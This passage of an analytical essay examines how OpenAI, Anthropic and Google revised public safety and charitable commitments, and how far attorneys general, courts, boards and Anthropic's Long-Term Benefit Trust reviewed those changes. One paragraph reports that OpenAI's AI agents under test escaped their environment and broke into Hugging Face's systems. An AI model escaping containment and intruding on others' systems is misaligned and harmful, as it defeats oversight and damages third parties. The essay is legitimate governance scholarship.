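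Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to examine a change on the list and bill the nonprofit for reasonable costs. A notice counts as filed only if it includes all material facts. Suppose the nonprofit sends a complete notice of a new company mission at 6 p.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027. The office treats it as filed on Tuesday, and the nonprofit may consent to the change from 23 March. The attorney general can use those three weeks to study the change, negotiate or prepare a lawsuit. The agreement does not require the nonprofit to wait for an answer, so the attorney general gets notice and a chance to object, but the change does not need prior approval.

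Under paragraph 24, disputes about the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and under paragraph 27 neither side can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore can't end the memorandum just by announcing that conditions have changed. It would have to persuade the attorney general or defend itself before a judge. OpenAI accepted a neutral forum for these promises, which its critics had been unable to get for the original ones.

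OpenAI would make the first judgment about how several of its promises apply. The commitment to stay in California is subject to the boards' legal duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission. The company's own board decides which of its directors count as independent. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds its special shares, and its board may give them up. A court could still ask whether a board had used these powers honestly.

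The two parties that signed the memorandum can also agree to cancel it. If a future attorney general did so, the fifty organizations behind the petition would have no contractual right to object.

### Non-objection as a form of review

Neither office produced a merits finding, though they fall short in somewhat different ways:

| Part of the test | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
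| Asked whether conditions had changed enough | No; it examined mission, control and fairness | No sign of it in the memorandum |
| Evidence beyond OpenAI's own account | Yes, from outside counsel and Moelis | The memorandum relies solely on OpenAI's information |
| Reasoned finding on the claim | None | None |

The memorandum does not mention computing costs, competitors or the need for capital. Its opening pages mention the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, but these have no bearing on whether a charity may change its structure.

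A non-objection is also weaker than an approval. California law requires the attorney general's consent before a nonprofit hospital can be sold, but OpenAI argued in its letter that this statute applies only to health facilities. Bonta's office only had to decide whether to sue, not whether to approve the restructuring, and it promised not to sue. Journalists often describe the result as an approval. The summary of *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026), for example, says that Delaware approved the restructuring.

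An attorney general can have good reasons not to sue even when a promisor's argument is poor. Suppose an office values a complete victory at 100 points and the concessions on offer at 60, and thinks it has an even chance of winning. A lawsuit is then worth 50 points on average, so the office should settle. It would settle on the same terms if it fully believed the promisor. Outsiders who see only the settlement cannot tell whether the office believed the promisor or was just unsure of winning.

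The reporting on California's talks suggests that bargaining mattered. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI's Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path* (2025), Bonta was prepared to sue but held back after OpenAI conceded several points, including the three weeks' notice. OpenAI had spent months stressing its importance to the state's economy and implicitly threatening to leave. San Francisco's mayor called Bonta to say how much the city wanted to keep the company. Shortly before the deal, Altman told Bonta that he wanted to stay, in a conversation the Journal calls decisive. Bonta was independent of OpenAI in that the company could not appoint or remove him, but he had reasons to settle that a judge would not have had.

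Still, there is a serious case that the two offices carried out a real review. They could demand documents and credibly threaten a lawsuit. They spent more than a year on the matter, and Delaware paid for its own experts. OpenAI changed the most important part of its plan in response. A court that could only allow or forbid the December plan might have left the nonprofit worse off or OpenAI unable to raise money. The offices instead found terms that preserved nonprofit control and let the company issue shares, which is close to what judges must do under *Rufo* when they fit a modification to the problem.

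That defense is persuasive about relief, but it doesn't help with coverage or cause, because neither office published a view on whether OpenAI should have foreseen its costs or had brought the funding deadline on itself. Another nonprofit lab with rising bills could learn from the outcome which concessions to offer, but not whether rising bills are a good enough reason to be released from a promise.

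Critics also doubt the value of the concessions. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The same article reports that Microsoft, which received about 27 percent of the company, obtained a promise that an independent expert panel would verify any OpenAI declaration that it had reached artificial general intelligence. With billions of dollars at stake, Microsoft could bargain for outside verification of a claim that affected its contract, while the public had to rely on its attorneys general to bargain for it.

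### Who else could bring the claim

The petitioners had asked Bonta to sue because they probably could not do so themselves. Members of the public generally lack standing to enforce a charity's purpose, with two main exceptions. The attorney general can authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf. A person can also sue by claiming a right of their own, for example as a donor who gave money for a specific purpose.

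Musk tried both. California's attorney general refused him relator status in April 2025, saying the office did not see how his action served the public interest, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The refusal reveals little about what the office thought of OpenAI's reasons for restructuring, because an attorney general can believe that a charity has gone wrong and still not want its competitor to run the state's case.

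That left Musk with his rights as a donor. He argued that he had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit with a particular mission. If so, his gifts had created a charitable trust that he could ask a court to enforce. He sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for breach of that trust and for unjust enrichment, and Microsoft for helping them.

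The donor's route is narrow because it depends on what the donor and the charity said to each other. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Musk relied on messages from 2015 in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years and Musk replied that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Altman later described a "pure play" nonprofit that would distribute safe AI widely. OpenAI's lawyers answered that these exchanges were too vague to create a trust. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that one lawyer told the jury the money had come with no strings attached.

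A donor who sends a check with a friendly note but no written restriction may be unable to enforce the purpose that persuaded them to give. Even a donor with a clear restriction can enforce only the trust attached to that gift. Musk's lawsuit was an indirect way to test a promise that OpenAI had made to everyone.

### The trial and the three-year limit

The trial opened in a federal court in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose findings she could adopt or reject. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late.

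Musk had three years to bring the trust claim from when he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the claim was too late if he knew or should have known before August 2021. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives later cut-off dates for the other two claims: August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

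OpenAI argued that the time limit for suing had started to run years earlier, because Musk's direct donations had ended in 2017 and OpenAI had publicly created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the caps on profits in 2023. The judge had twice declined to decide this question before trial because it depended on disputed facts, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jurors believed OpenAI's version and stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

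Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding that the claims were filed too late and dismissed them from the bench. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, referring to the dates. She said that a brief written ruling would follow, but she can adopt the finding without discussing whether OpenAI's reasons were good.

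Musk called the verdict "a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, who had also signed the letter to Bonta, called it a substantive decision that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Savitt was partly right, because the jury rejected Musk's account of what he learned and when. But the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had held Musk's gifts in trust, whether it had broken that trust, or whether changed circumstances could have justified doing so.

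### What the court heard about money

The trial produced evidence on the capital-needs claim. Witnesses testified under oath, and the parties submitted hundreds of pages of emails, texts and notes, including Brockman's diaries. This was a much better public record than either attorney general left.

The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that its circumstances changed. In 2015, Altman was asking Musk for $30 million. By 2017, the founders were arguing about how to raise billions, and Michigan Public reports that they had become convinced they needed a for-profit arm to compete. Gold and Delouya report that OpenAI considered many ways of raising money, including a cryptocurrency. This is some evidence that it looked for alternatives, but it does not show how seriously OpenAI pursued those that would have kept it purely charitable.

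OpenAI also argued that Musk himself had supported a for-profit arm, provided he could control it. If true, this weakens his complaint a good deal, but it matters less to the public, which had no part in those conversations.

Musk's side used the record to attack the motives behind the change. Brockman had written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, and he now held a stake in it worth $30 billion. Musk's lawyers also told the court that Altman owned more than $1.65 billion in companies that had since made large deals with OpenAI. The Manhattan hospital case showed that a judge can accept that costs have risen and still distrust a board's reasons for its solution. Brockman's and Altman's financial interests would have been relevant to cause and relief if the court had reached those questions.

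Even a full decision might not have covered all of OpenAI's promise. Law360 reports that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept the parties from presenting evidence on AI safety, telling them the case was about an alleged breach of charitable trust. A judgment on that record would have dealt mainly with money, control and what the founders had agreed, even though safety was central to OpenAI's stated purpose.

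### Gradual change and late claims

If an organization gives up a promise slowly enough, time limits on lawsuits may keep it from ever having to defend its reasons in court. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its new subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped. Even the April 2025 petitioners thought that arrangement technically acceptable, so a donor who sued at once might well have lost. A donor who waited to see whether the safeguards would hold risked a ruling that the limitations period had begun in 2019.

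The limits still serve a purpose, because memories fade, and investors and employees had built their plans around the new structure by the time Musk sued. Musk was also an unusually well-informed donor who had sat on the board and taken part in the 2017 arguments. A jury might be more forgiving toward a donor who had only read OpenAI's announcements.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the summer of 2026, International Business Times still described that appeal as a vow, while the appeal his company xAI had brought concerned a separate dispute over trade secrets. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the verdict rested on facts. If Musk did succeed, he would probably get another hearing in the trial court,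 where a judge or jury might finally have to rule on the merits.

The verdict did not decide anything for the attorneys general, who were not parties to the lawsuit. But in April 2026, shortly before the trial, OpenAI told both offices that the case could undermine its October settlements with them and asked them to investigate Musk, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*.

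### The listing and the 2026 investigations

On the day OpenAI announced the restructuring, Altman applied the capital-needs argument to a stock-market listing too, saying it was the most likely path "given the capital needs that we'll have". By June 2026 the company had filed confidentially for a listing. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI at the time, but over user safety, data practices and child protection.

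The memorandum does not include going public among the changes that require 21 days' notice. OpenAI would have to give Bonta that notice only if going public involved a change of control or weakened the nonprofit's special shares. Without either change, the nonprofit would keep its legal control, although the company would have many more shareholders hoping for a profit.

A coalition of OpenAI's critics sent Bonta a letter asking him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing and to check whether OpenAI was honoring the memorandum, according to the Economic Security Project. In May 2026 the coalition also accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing over their shares in Cerebras, a supplier of computing equipment, according to ArcaMax. The critics' own *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) notes that OpenAI met at least one deadline. It appointed the AI safety researcher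 Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board in September, about six weeks before it had to add another director who did not also sit on the company's board. The board then had two such directors out of eleven.

The attorneys general went back to OpenAI that autumn for a different reason. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. He described an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Baker reported that Delaware had served its own subpoena by early November.

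On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company said it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

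The non-objection did not prevent this lawsuit, because Bonta had reserved his rights and the memorandum does not affect other litigation. But the allegations raise doubts about his method in 2025, when he relied solely on what OpenAI told him, since his office now accuses the company of making deceptive promises about safety. His office also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested these allegations. If the case reaches trial, the judge will have to decide whether OpenAI ran its tests unlawfully, but need not decide whether the cost of computing ever justified changing the charity's structure.

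## Company boards and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as reviewers

An AI company that wants to relax its safety framework usually takes the change to its board. Anthropic also consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which helps choose the directors. These bodies can see confidential test results and meet within days, which a court can't easily do. But they are part of the promisor's own governance structure, so the value of their approval depends on how independent they are.

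### Independent of whom

A reviewer can be independent of three things:

- Management: executives did not choose the reviewer, cannot remove it, and do not control what it sees.
- Shareholders: the reviewer owns no shares, and shareholders cannot replace it.
- The company's interest in release: the reviewer has no reason of its own to want the company to get out of the promise.

Judge Fried was independent of the Manhattan hospital in all these ways, but company bodies rarely are.

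Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on its board, and its president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. An entity controlled by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes for the other seats. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, all its directors have to weigh shareholders' financial interests, including what keeping a promise would cost shareholders.

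A board committee can exclude executives. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, but both have the same duties to shareholders as other directors. The company's safety policy gives this committee no role in approving changes.

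The trust is further from the business than a company board is. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the special shares that let them choose directors carry no economic rights. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust is meant to have five trustees. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to work through the directors they elect.

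A trustee who owns no shares can still have a sincere reason to favor releasing Anthropic from a promise. The trust exists to help Anthropic serve its mission, and the trustee may accept Anthropic's argument that responsible developers lose the ability to serve that mission if they fall behind.

| Body | Independent of management? | Independent of shareholders? | Independent of the interest in release? |
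|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Partly: two executives sit on it, but the trust elects the majority | Partly: it must weigh their interests | No |
| Its safety and risk committee | Mostly | Partly, for the same reason | No |
| LTBT | Mostly, but it gets much of its information from management | Yes, if the trustees are as disinterested as Anthropic intends | Partly: trustees may believe the mission requires release |

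The trust's position may also be less secure than its power over board seats suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Standard reports that Anthropic's filing also provides for an end to the trust's special shares, as part of arrangements meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

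### Why Anthropic rewrote its promise

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a version of Anthropic's safety framework, describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general commitment with narrower ones.

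In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. The thresholds were ambiguous. The policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, but tests often could not show whether it had.
2. The political climate had turned against regulation. Governments were giving priority to competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level.
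3. Anthropic could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which says that the highest of its security standards is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

In biology, for example, the thresholds became ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such a trial finishes, developers have released more powerful models.

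Anthropic had described a similar difficulty two weeks before the rewrite. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. The entry supports Anthropic's account of the tests, but it also shows that one of the old policy's more demanding requirements might soon have applied.

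These reasons don't support a claim of changed circumstances equally well. The political shift is a real change that outsiders can check. The trouble with the tests is closer to a discovery, because Anthropic found that its thresholds had always been harder to apply than it thought.

The claim is weaker on coverage. Anthropic says that when it wrote the first policy, it recognized that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, but hoped governments would be helping by then. So it foresaw the problem but was too optimistic about government help. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a foreseen change would not be grounds for release. A judge following *Rufo* would ask whether Anthropic had made its promise in good faith and had made a reasonable effort to keep it.

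Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace of AI development, though it didn't create the political climate. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, that includes $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. A reviewer would want to know how much such decisions had increased the competitive pressure that Anthropic now cites.

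The reasons also justify different amounts of relief. If tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, Anthropic could treat doubtful cases as dangerous, as it says it had been doing. If nobody can meet the highest security standard, it could drop that requirement and keep the others. It had already implemented a set of stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, at what it called reasonable cost.

Anthropic kept part of the old promise and took on new disclosure duties. It plans to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, and it must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its view of the overall danger and whether the benefits justify it. Nobody outside the company decided whether these duties were a fair exchange for release from the rest of the promise.

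### A situation that "has not yet arisen"

The case for broader relief rests on competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could be less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

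Anthropic admitted only that no developer had yet paused for safety and been overtaken by less careful ones, not that all its rivals had good safeguards. Even so, it sought release on the basis of a prediction. The admission remains, in the same words, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version.

Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher capability levels, and there is a decent argument for acting early. A company that waits until a rival overtakes it may have to decide in a hurry, with a lot of money at stake. Changing the policy in advance lets it explain itself openly and gives others time to respond.

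But a prediction is harder to check than an event, and Anthropic could have prepared without giving up the commitment first. It could have promised to keep its safeguards until a rival went ahead without them. The previous version of its policy contained an exception of roughly that kind.

### From an escape clause to a conditional promise

Anthropic's policy has always had some way out, but the conditions have changed a good deal:

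| Version | When Anthropic could proceed with weaker safeguards | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, from September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent | Consult governments and publish its case as far as possible |
| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | If another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
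| 3.0 to 3.4, from February 2026 | In most cases, unless one of the commitments about competitors applies | Explain the risks and benefits in a Risk Report |

None of these versions let an outsider decide whether the condition was met, though the early ones at least tied relaxation to an event that outsiders might have been able to observe.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed the policy instead of using the exception, so it did not need to show that the event required by the exception had happened. The old policy allowed amendments with the board's approval, after consultation with the trust, and did not say how much circumstances had to change first. Strict conditions on an escape clause protect the public very little if the promisor can rewrite the whole promise without meeting them.

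The commitments about competitors are now in Appendix A of the policy. They cover three scenarios.

In one scenario, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

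In another scenario, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.

In the last scenario, a competitor adopts one significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

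These terms do not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. In that case Anthropic does not promise a delay and says only that it would strongly consider a pause. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

The new terms also change what happens when Anthropic is unsure how its competitors are behaving. Under version 2, Anthropic had to conclude that a rival was behaving dangerously before it could lower its own safeguards, so the promise stayed in force if it could not tell. Under Appendix A, the duty to delay begins only when there is clear or strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty leaves Anthropic free of that duty. Anthropic expects to lack enough information in many cases.

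Suppose three rivals have highly capable models and Anthropic is 90 percent confident in each one's safeguards. If those judgments are independent, the chance that all three rivals' safeguards are adequate is about 73 percent, and with five rivals it is 59 percent. Anthropic could honestly decide that this was not strong evidence that all of them were adequate, in which case its commitment to match its rivals would not apply. As in Tyson's case against IBP, the burden of proof could decide the outcome.

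### The board approves and the trust advises

Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also oversees the policy's implementation, approves decisions about models, and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. The chief executive sits on the board, and so takes part in both proposing and approving changes.

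Consultation requires the board to hear the trust's advice but not to follow it. If all five trustees oppose an amendment and the seven directors approve it four to three, the amendment takes effect. The trust could later remove directors it had elected, and that threat may give its advice some force. But replacing directors is a drastic response to a disagreement over one clause, and the new directors would then have to reverse the change.

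The public has even less opportunity to object. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so a change can apply the day it is published. The FTC's petition process and OpenAI's agreement with California both normally allow at least three weeks for objections. Anthropic amended its policy four times in the four and a half months after version 3.0.

### Where the trust has a veto

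The trust has more power when a model's marginal risk plays a major role in justifying a decision to go ahead with it. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds given the dangers that other developers' systems already pose. In these cases, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and trust are told afterwards.

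The trustees' review is the closest thing in Anthropic's rules to outside approval of a changed-circumstances claim. A company that relies on marginal risk is claiming that its rivals have made its usual standard pointless. When Anthropic does this, it must use the Risk Report to show the trustees how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, what benefits would come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

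The veto has gaps, however, because the policy does not say who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role". It requires the extra analysis whenever Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and bases its decision partly on marginal risk, so management could admit to relying on it and still maintain that the role was minor. The trustees would see the report and could object, but only after the executives had made their decision.

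Review by the board or trust may also come too late. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March and releases a much more capable model on 1 May. It must publish a separate analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy does not expressly require the board or trust to approve it. The next full report might not appear until 1 September. If the trustees objected then, customers would already have been using the model for four months.

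The board can also amend the rule that gives the trust its veto, and it only consults the trust on amendments. A more secure arrangement would require the trust's consent to any change that reduced its powers.

### Evidence that management did not prepare

In ordinary cases the trustees receive the Risk Report, the executives' decision and feedback from other employees. That is more than many boards get, but all of it comes from inside the company. Version 3.2, adopted on 29 April 2026, gave the LTBT the power to ask for an external review of all or part of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also added a requirement that Anthropic brief the LTBT regularly.

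Without such a request, external review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, meaning that readers of the public version could not properly judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The trust can request a review even if neither condition is met.

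The rules for choosing reviewers cover all three kinds of independence fairly well. A reviewing organization cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers cannot have close personal ties to anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and may publish criticism, as long as they do not disclose confidential information.

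External reviewers' comments may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. If the trustees receive a report on 1 March, a reviewer might receive it on 8 March and reply on 7 April. The board and the trust could have approved it weeks earlier. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before they decide, and may later require this. For now, trustees with a veto can get the same result by refusing to vote until the review arrives.

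Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover substantive outcomes, so it could show that the board consulted the trust before voting on an amendment, but not that the amendment was justified.

### Redefining the threshold

Anthropic can also change its obligations without amending the promise, by redefining a "highly capable" model. That definition determines when external review is compulsory and when most of Appendix A applies.

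In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research.

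The July 2026 changes settled a difficult case for the acceleration route. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. Other sources of progress then weaken, so the rate would fall to 5 points without AI's help, but AI systems doing research bring it back up to 10. AI has doubled the speed of research, but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because there would be no strong reason to expect progress to keep accelerating.

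That is a reasonable view of the threshold's purpose, but it also means that Anthropic could automate much of its research without triggering the compulsory review. An independent reviewer could help decide whether the definition is too generous.

Not every revision has made the thresholds easier to avoid. The current threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is stricter than the one in version 3.0 in one respect and looser in another. It covers damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, while version 3.0 covered only damage far beyond that of COVID-19. But it also requires a model to substitute for scarce experts, while version 3.0 required only that it could significantly help an expert-backed team.

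Anthropic had also changed rules after failing to follow them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most. It deserves credit for disclosing lapses that outsiders might never have learned of, but it decided how serious they were and what the new rules should be.

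### Self-grading and the case for candor

Critics object that Anthropic now sets many of its own goals and grades itself on them. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public targets that the company does not treat as hard commitments. One target, set in February 2026, was an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses.

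Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic fixed the comparison in advance, which makes it a better test than a vague statement of progress, but Anthropic also ran the comparison and judged the result.

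In Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin also objects that version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Self-grading matters more after that change, because a poor grade no longer has to lead to a pause. Dario Amodei replied by listing costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were expensive. They are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but they don't show that it needed to be released from this promise.

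One argument in Anthropic's defense is that the policy was always open to revision. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be a living document, and anyone who read the amendment rules knew that the board could change it. This is a serious answer to an accusation of breach, but a less persuasive one to people who relied on the policy's central commitment and expected the amendments to deal with thresholds and testing methods.

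The second argument is about honesty. Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, then claimed to have kept its promise. It rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Openly admitting that a commitment can't be kept is better than falsely claiming compliance, and it gives governments useful information. But candor doesn't remove the need for a reviewer. A company can be candid and still let someone else decide how much of the promise to release, and Anthropic's candor helps a reviewer make that decision.

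Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Version 3 relies more on Anthropic's willingness to do this.

The trust's opinion would be valuable here because Anthropic had to consult it, but neither the company's announcement of version 3.0 nor the policy's changelog reports what the trust advised. The trust can express its views publicly in the closing commentary it contributes to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a report the company plans to publish every year. That commentary is about two pages long, which is enough for an opinion but hardly for a full assessment of the evidence.

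### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, deals with competitors through an exception. In the version that OpenAI published in April 2025, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable protection. OpenAI may do so only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
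- judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This is narrower than Anthropic's 2026 approach, because a rival has to act first. The conditions also separate the outside event from the choice of response, much as the WTO panel did with Russia's security exception. Outsiders could often check whether a rival had released a dangerous system, although its safeguards might be secret.

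The promise to stay more protective than the rival gives little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then weaken its own considerably and still keep the promise. The main limit is therefore that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI judges that itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, advises the company's leaders, who decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the process.

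The terms that the attorneys general secured allow OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to halt a release, so it is better placed than a group of employees to refuse. But the SSC is a committee of a charity whose ability to make grants depends heavily on OpenAI's success, whereas Anthropic's trust holds shares with no economic value. The framework also does not require the SSC to publish a reasoned decision when OpenAI uses the exception.

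### Google's weapons pledge

Google changed its promise without using an exception. In 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon project that analyzed drone footage, it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed the list.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the revised principles in a company blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and increasingly complex geopolitics, and argued that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out weapons.

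International competition had probably intensified since 2018. That might have justified some defense work, such as protecting military networks from hackers, but it does not by itself explain why Google needed to drop the whole list. Google had adopted the pledge because of a military contract, so it knew governments would want its technology for defense. A reviewer would have asked about this, but Google's post did not mention an outside review.

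### How the three cases fare on the four-part test

| Part of the test | Anthropic's 2026 rewrite | OpenAI's exception for rivals | Google's 2025 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the promisor | The board only partly; the trust more so, but it only advises | Company leaders decide, and the SSC oversees them | No outside reviewer named |
| Asked whether conditions had changed enough | The amendment rules do not require this question | Yes, but the company answers it | No sign of it |
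| Evidence beyond the promisor's own account | None reported in the announcement | Not required, though OpenAI must share information | None reported |
| Reasoned finding | Anthropic gave reasons; its announcement includes no finding by the board or trust | Public acknowledgment, but no ruling | The company gave its own reasons |

If management asked Anthropic's trust to approve a Risk Report that relied on marginal risk, the trust could come much closer to passing by commissioning an external review, waiting for it, comparing it with the company's account of its competitors, and publishing its reasons. The policy allows all of this, but it does not require the trustees to wait for outside evidence or explain their decision.

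## Outside panels, regulators and auditors

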